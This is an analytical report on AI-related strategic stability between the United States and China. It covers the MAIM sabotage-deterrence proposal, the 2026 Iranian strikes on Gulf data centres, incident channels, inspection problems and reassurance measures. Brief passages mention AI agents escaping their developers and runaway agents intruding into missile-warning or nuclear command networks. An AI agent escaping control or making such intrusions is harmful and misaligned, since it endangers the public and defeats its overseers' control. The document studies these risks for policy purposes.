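The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War phrase "mutual assured destruction". It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI.

One argument for expecting sabotage starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents, while a state that lost control of it could endanger everybody. No promise of good behaviour would reassure the rivals, so they would try to disable any project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would gain much by bidding for dominance.

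A worried state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps would give the rival a chance to back down. The threat could come from either side. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the argument, suggests that the United States might threaten Chinese data centres if China were about to build AI that could rapidly improve itself. Russia might threaten whichever country was ahead, since it has little chance of building such AI first.

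MAIM is both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they make the threat more orderly. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these figures give about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. They also imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

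The scheme can work only if a state can detect a dangerous project, recognise when it has crossed a threshold, and disable it, all without provoking a much larger response.

### Seeing the danger in time

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several critics of MAIM by arguing that frontier AI is easy to watch, because its data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily and most laboratories have weak security. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, answer that developers may learn to conceal training or spread it across many sites. Even if a rival can see the buildings, it may not be able to tell what the AI inside can do.

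Anthropic's disclosure about its training strengthens the critics' case, since 30,000 H100 chips could have trained most of its 2026 models in a little over three months. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 42 megawatts, or about one seven-hundredth of the capacity of the world's AI data centres. Such a project would be hard to spot by satellite. Running thousands of automated researchers and their experiments would probably take far more power, so Hendrycks and Khoja's point holds better for that kind of project than for training a single model.

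Inspections would help states detect violations, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that this reasoning is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, yet it is supposed to gain the means of detection by making that threat. It could instead threaten something else the rival values, but that would be ordinary blackmail, with a greater risk of war. Jason Ross Arnold also argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

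A state must also decide which development would justify sabotage. Hendrycks proposes acting against an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. He expects this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Abecassis thinks it might happen too fast. He also points out that companies approach full automation gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Making a model better at ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, and a model can improve a good deal after its training ends, sometimes in ways its developers did not foresee.

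Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a line, but say deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument less than it seems to, because a government that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile, whereas an AI company automating its research for commercial reasons could cross a line set by China without anyone in the US government noticing.

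Hendrycks and Khoja think small early attacks could themselves show a rival what the attacker will not tolerate. That would work only if the rival understood the message, and it might instead see a minor act of sabotage as an accident, a crime or preparation for something worse.

### What sabotage could achieve

The case for MAIM looks stronger when it comes to the vulnerability of today's AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Defending everything would take time and money that a company in a close race would rather spend on research.

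Delaying a project is much easier than stopping it. Developers keep copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack they can usually go back to the last good copy. According to Abecassis, even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread over many sites with different owners. In war games he watched about superintelligence, American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other and both slowed down, but he had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development. As with the Taiwan war games, the results depend on the designers' assumptions.

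Delaney mentions that if China had tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the US military might not trust it. The model would then be less useful as a weapon, though still useful to a company.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions whether even an effective threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or continues and suffers an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to keep it.

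A simple model shows what would change that calculation. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state that builds it, sabotage stops the project with probability *s*, and being attacked costs the state *K* on top of the lost project. If the state holds back, it gets *B*. It will continue as long as

100(1 − *s*) − *sK* > *B*.

| Value of holding back (*B*) | Extra harm from an attack (*K*) | Chance of success that sabotage needs in order to deter |
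|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 40 | 5 | 57% |
| 40 | 100 | 30% |

The top row is the case Rehman and his colleagues describe. Sabotage that does little harm beyond the project deters only if it is almost certain to succeed. An attacker can make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening far more damage, as in the second row. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift in this direction, which he considers much more dangerous than threatening only the AI project.

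In the third row, holding back has some value because the rival holds back too. Sabotage then needs to work only a little more than half the time. Delaney similarly suggests that China might offer to limit its own AI in return for American restraint. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would have little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat of sabotage could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. If it continued anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", though the phrase doesn't specify how far they might escalate.

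### Where the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails

Wildeford and Delaney find that attacks on AI projects lack, or may lack, the features that made nuclear deterrence work during the Cold War. Both sides then had secure second-strike forces, could see a large missile attack coming, could tell who had launched it, and understood all of this beforehand.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state would sabotage a project because the project looked dangerous, so the state wouldn't need to be able to survive a first strike. The risk of sabotage could also deter a rival even if the victim never learned who was responsible. They prefer a comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

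But that comparison is also imperfect, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer the 2025 bombing. If the United States or China attacked the other's AI projects, the attacker would have to worry about nuclear retaliation while doubting that the attack had worked.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War neither side could gain by striking first, so both could safely wait. Under MAIM each side relies on being able to strike first, and waiting is dangerous because a rival that finishes its superintelligence may be able to block any later attack. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM trades some crisis stability for a chance of slowing the race.

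Mazarr thinks leaders will feel less of this pressure, because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small and uneven steps. He reports that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of decisive disadvantage soon. If he is right, China has little reason to attack American AI, but the main argument for MAIM is weaker.

Game theory offers some support for MAIM as a prediction. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.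 In Root's simplest game, mutual sabotage is a bad outcome that the players cannot escape, whereas Hendrycks and his colleagues hope that the fear of sabotage will lead to restraint.

### Data centres in the Iran war

In early 2025, an attack on a commercial data centre was still mostly theoretical. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that launching missiles at data centres was "beyond the pale". In March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iran sent swarms of drones against American data centres in the Gulf, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The drones damaged facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

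In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The claim comes from one side in a war, but Amazon has confirmed serious and lasting damage. On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, which are groups of one or more data centres meant to keep working if another zone fails (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones.

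Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Customers who had kept copies only within Bahrain fared worse, because Amazon had designed its backup system on the assumption that a disaster would not hit several zones at once. The attacks also made the Gulf less attractive to investors. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of a five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

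These attacks support both sides of the argument over MAIM. A country much weaker than the United States disabled American data centres for more than six months, which shows that they are vulnerable. But Amazon kept operating in other regions, and there is no sign that the strikes slowed the development of frontier models, which mostly takes place in the United States.

The Iranian strikes reveal little about how a nuclear-armed state would respond to an attack on its own territory, because Bahrain and the Emirates have no nuclear weapons and the United States was already at war with Iran. The war also didn't begin over AI. Karl Mueller had already noted, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI facilities could become targets in a war fought for other reasons, such as one over Taiwan. The strikes make that more plausible, since Chinese and American planners now have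 an example to study.

### Protection, threats and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways of averting attacks on AI projects into three strategies, the first of which he calls "protect and preempt". To protect its projects, a state can intercept attacks, conceal or harden its facilities, or build spare capacity. Protection works whether or not the rival believes any promise or threat, but the state must pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. It may also fail to discourage attacks that carry almost no risk for the attacker. A hacker, for example, may keep trying even if the chance of success is tiny. Preempting means destroying the rival's means of attack before it can use them, which could start the conflict the state wants to avoid.

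Under a "threaten and respond" strategy, a state warns that it will retaliate against anyone who attacks its AI projects. This could be cheaper than guarding every laboratory and power line. The threat is believable for a missile strike, because everyone would know who fired it, but less so for covert sabotage. Small attacks are also hard to punish proportionately. Wildeford and Delaney describe a version in which the United States commits to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and hides its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines.

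A "reassure and reward" approach makes peace more attractive to the rival, for instance through openness or shared technology. Mazarr favours each country formally promising not to attack the other's AI projects, together with better protection. China may need less persuading than MAIM's proponents assume. Mueller suggests its leaders might be content to copy AGI after Americans build it, in which case sabotage would damage something China hoped to use. Russia has less chance of catching up, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason to attack.

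These strategies can work against each other, and specialists disagree most about protection. Mazarr and Mueller think well-protected projects are stabilising because they give a rival less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, since an invulnerable project would leave the rival with no way to stop a bid for dominance. In the worst case, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI projects would become so resistant to hacking and other sabotage that MAIM would depend on missile threats alone.

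Better security at American AI projects might alarm Chinese leaders if they think AI will soon let the United States disarm China, but not much if they see it as a source of economic growth. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, but weaker security would also help thieves and terrorists, who have no interest in a stable balance.

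### How a strike could escalate

Hendrycks and his colleagues see sabotage as self-defence against a state that is trying to dominate everyone else. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The risk of escalation depends on how the victim sees the attack, and an American president would be unlikely to accept that an attack on an American company was China defending itself. The president would also face political pressure not to give in to blackmail.

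Covert sabotage has the best chance of drawing only a limited response. The United States did not answer the Volt Typhoon intrusions with force, although those hackers had not yet disrupted anything. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attack that spread from a data centre to the regional power grid might do that much damage.

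A missile strike would be far more dangerous. The Chinese missiles best able to reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads. If China put a conventional warhead on one and fired it at a data centre, American officers would have about half an hour to guess what it carried. The United States has more ways to strike China with conventional weapons, but its aircraft would probably have to attack air defences on the way. Chinese commanders could mistake these attacks for the start of a campaign against their nuclear forces.

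Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want data centres built in remote places, away from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and cause less alarm. But private AI data centres at Oak Ridge and Savannah River would be near nuclear weapons plants. Even if an attacker meant to hit only the computers, American leaders could reasonably conclude that it was targeting their nuclear weapons programme.

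Even a successful attack might have to be repeated. Suppose each attack delays a rival by six months and carries a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. Holding the rival back for three years would take six attacks, with a combined risk of about 6 percent, and ten years would take 20 attacks, with a combined risk of about 18 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only for "some years", until governments can check each other's projects by agreement. The longer those agreements take to reach, the more often a state may have to choose between attacking again and letting its rival continue.

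## Agreements and other restraints

Governments that fear each other's AI could try to limit the danger through agreements instead of sabotage. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons and had promised to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but they had accepted no limits on AI itself.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

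In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Their statement covers only the final decision, so either country may still use AI to detect an attack, choose targets or advise its leaders. Officials from the two countries had held one round of AI talks in Geneva that May, without reaching an agreement.

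Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. Both are economic officials, and neither is in charge of nuclear forces. A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to create a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

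Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the September announcement left unclear which events the incident channel would cover and what each side would tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations and set out a more detailed agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would first define a "major risk", then settle which incidents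 to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The account also wanted more countries to join discussions of AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, the understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war, but it is vaguer. A commander who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute would count as "involved", and Bessent did not say what makes an action "major". More than a week later, neither government had explained how the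 understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the separate November round of the AI dialogue took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described it on 24 November as due that month. Bessent's account covered only the presidents' meeting. Neither government appears to have published a definition of a major risk, a list of incidents to report or a joint text. The presidents' next chance to settle these points is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they must also decide the future of their trade truce.

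### What Cold War agreements had that these lack

Lonergan treats the steps agreed in September as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and help rivals understand each other's actions, making accidental escalation less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted many such measures during the Cold War. She argues that the September steps are not arms control because they would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

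The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

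A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for an AI incident channel. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems that could create such a risk. An AI agent's intrusion into a warning network might well have met that condition. The two governments had largely settled in advance which events were serious enough to report, so officers had less to decide during an emergency.

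Later measures were even more specific. From 1972, the American and Soviet navies met every year to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, European and North American states had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and accept inspections if another state suspected a violation.

AI incidents are harder to count than troops and tanks, which belong to governments. A company will usually be the first to know that its AI agent has escaped, but it may be slow to notice or to tell the victim, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Either deadline could be far too late in a military crisis. A channel between Washington and Beijing would therefore need domestic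 laws that made companies report quickly, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes such a federal law less likely. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese state account that his state could try out cooperation with China first. California can set reporting rules for its companies, but it can't make commitments on behalf of the American armed forces.

### The experts' proposals

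American and Chinese specialists had suggested some of the missing detail two weeks before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne reports that the dialogue helps inform official talks, though neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

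Sisson would give only people the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently attacking nuclear command systems or deciding to use nuclear weapons, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, since each could otherwise apply the term to very different degrees of automation, as the Shenzhen understanding allows.

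These rules would still allow a person to order an attack on a nuclear command system, which could be just as dangerous. They would also be hard to check, because the victim of a cyberattack can't see whether a person or a program started it. And if both countries promised that only people would launch such attacks, the victim of a runaway AI agent might be more likely to think that someone had ordered the intrusion.

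Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents could correct that mistake by letting one government tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But a government caught in a deliberate intrusion could make the same claim. The hotline would help more if the caller also had to hand over technical records, or shut the agent down while the other side watched.

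A call also helps only if someone answers it, and Chinese officials refused to do so during the balloon dispute of 2023. The problem in the United States is that responsibility is split between the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, whereas China's Foreign Ministry handles AI and nuclear arms control in the same department.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why agreeing to limit AI would be much harder than setting up a hotline. AI falls into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine a system closely to learn what it is for. AI is also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so a close examination would reveal far more than whether the country was complying.

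A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, but an inspector who visits it learns little about the country's tanks, aircraft or banks. An inspector examining a frontier AI model, by contrast, might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

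A simple calculation shows how the two problems combine. Let *G* be what a state gains if both sides observe a limit, *t* the share of its AI work that inspectors must see to catch cheating, and *L* what it would lose if its rival saw everything. The state has reason to accept inspections only if

*tL* < *G*.

Suppose a country would gain 10 from an agreement (*G* = 10). If it would lose 5 by fully exposing its nuclear energy industry, it can let inspectors see everything. If it would lose 100 by fully exposing its AI, it can let them see less than a tenth. An AI agreement would then need either military AI that inspectors can recognise from the outside or inspection methods that reveal less, such as chips that confirm how much computing someone has done without disclosing the program.

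AI is making military systems harder to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe describe a cargo ship with AI navigation that a navy could fit with missile launchers. Because the armed ship would need no crew quarters, it might look like any other cargo ship. Civilian drones that survey crops could also survey a battlefield after small software changes.

But governments can choose to make weapons easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while leaving space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. Neither government made these choices to help inspectors, but they made missiles and space rockets easy to tell apart.

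Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements in the narrow area of AI use in nuclear weapons systems. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so a rule agreed now could stay relevant for years even if the models changed every few months. Companies also publish some of their testing methods, which gives negotiators standards they can cite without exposing a secret programme. This argument best supports rules of conduct, such as keeping AI out of launch decisions, and gives little support to limits on how capable a country's AI may become.

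### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. Members would agree on standards for AI in weapons. They might run it on separate networks with special hardware, train it on separate data or give it a technical watermark that civilian models lack. A rival could then observe a military build-up without searching every commercial data centre, and governments would find it harder to hide weapons behind civilian projects.

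The proposal relies on self-interest. Governments might pay more for products that met the standards, shut suppliers that didn't meet them out of their markets, and cover some of the cost of complying. Rivals have colluded in this way before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined other exporters in restricting sales of nuclear technology, even though they were competing in almost everything else.

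If military AI were kept separate from commercial AI, the leading state would lose some of the military benefit of its commercial lead. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Patell and Guest. Separate military versions would cost more and might lag behind the commercial models. China, whose civil and military industries are closely linked, would face a similar loss. Current American policy is bringing the two sectors closer together, as the plans for private data centres at nuclear weapons sites show.

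A dishonest member of the cartel could mark only some of its military systems. Inspectors would then have to search civilian systems, which the marks were meant to avoid. The involvement of companies might make such cheating riskier, because a company that secretly supplied unmarked military AI could lose its foreign customers. But American export controls already keep many Chinese companies out of the market for the best chips, so the United States can't easily threaten them with exclusion.

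Vaynman and Volpe assume that the two countries will reach major advances at about the same time and that neither will be sure how long a lead will last. Under those conditions, both would have reason to want rules. A government that expected to pull far ahead would be less willing to accept them.

### Preparing for a rival's advance

States can also reduce the danger without a detailed agreement. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

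Resilience matters most in the plan. Besides protecting data centres, the United States would strengthen its power grids, hospitals and computer networks, and train people to keep working when systems fail. It would also preserve many ways of retaliating so that, as with second-strike forces in the Cold War, no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

The leading state would have to pay for all this and give up the option of sabotaging its rival. The rival could sign the promise and then race ahead under its protection. Mazarr answers that continued investment would let the United States keep up. But heavy investment may alarm the rival, and close surveillance of AI laboratories can look like preparation for sabotage. Mazarr concedes that his reasoning could fail if a single breakthrough suddenly left one side facing strategic defeat.

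The "AGI Rideout" strategy relies less on promises. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller, who proposed the strategy, want the United States to be able to absorb an attack on its AI industry in a similar way, and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is meant to keep as many options open as possible, whichever country reaches AGI first, rather than to slow the race.

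Resilience is expensive. If backup sites and tighter security added 10 percent to the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year, they would cost $67 billion, more than the CHIPS Act provided for semiconductors. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller expects companies to resist spending on resilience unless they are convinced they need it.

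A rival could exploit this strategy less than Mazarr's, because the United States would not be relying on the rival's promises. The rival could still use the time to catch up, but it could do that in an ordinary race too. The strategy's countermeasures are a greater concern. A better defence against AI-guided missiles might also stop missiles fired in retaliation, and China could respond by building more missiles. The other half of the strategy, resilience, is safer because measures such as backup data centres threaten nobody.

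Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, since a frightened rival may believe it. The government would give up almost nothing by following this advice, but companies and investors talk about AGI far more than officials do, and they have a financial interest in making it sound revolutionary.

### Making restraint believable

If the United States pulled far ahead anyway, it would need to convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest examine which signals a rival might believe. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill is a poor signal, because an aggressive government would spend at least as much as a peaceful one. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any American government, and an aggressive one would also gain 50 by dominating its rivals later. A peaceful government would then spend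 up to 10 on reassurance, and an aggressive one up to 60.

A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise works better. If breaking it meant forfeiting 60, an aggressive government would no longer gain by attacking, while a peaceful one would lose nothing. But the penalty has to grow with the gain from domination. If AI raised that gain to 500, a forfeit of 60 would no longer deter an attack.

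The table lists some of the measures that Patell and Guest consider. They regard the last two as speculative.

| Measure | What the United States would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model specifications | Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI should behave | Anyone with the model's parameters can cheaply retrain it |
| Hardware limits | Use chips that stop AI from acquiring certain dangerous abilities | The technology may be years away, and ordinary research could still produce new weapons |
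| Oversight of secret weapons | Stop the Pentagon from hiding AI-derived programmes from most of Congress | The change might suggest that such weapons are close |
| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | One earlier bill covered only combat lasting more than a week |
| Chips in escrow | Keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely and lose them if it attacks | It might take the chips back by force |
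| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | Engineers would have to define aggression in terms that a sensor can recognise |

Measures that are easy to adopt tend to be easy to reverse. A president could approve a model specification this year and a successor could delete it. Putting a large share of the country's chips under foreign control would be harder to reverse, because losing access to them would hurt any president. But few American politicians would agree to this, and Patell and Guest themselves doubt that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today. They think several weaker measures together might be enough to reassure an uncertain rival.

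A rival could try to exploit these measures by bribing or threatening the country that held the chips, or by keeping its own attacks just below the level at which an active shield would fire. It might also hint at preventive war to win further concessions. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to benefit the United States by making such a war less likely, and that American leaders sometimes designed their nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War. Under the promise they have in mind, the United States would give up only the use of AI to threaten another country's survival, and would remain free to defend Taiwan, arm its allies and compete for markets.
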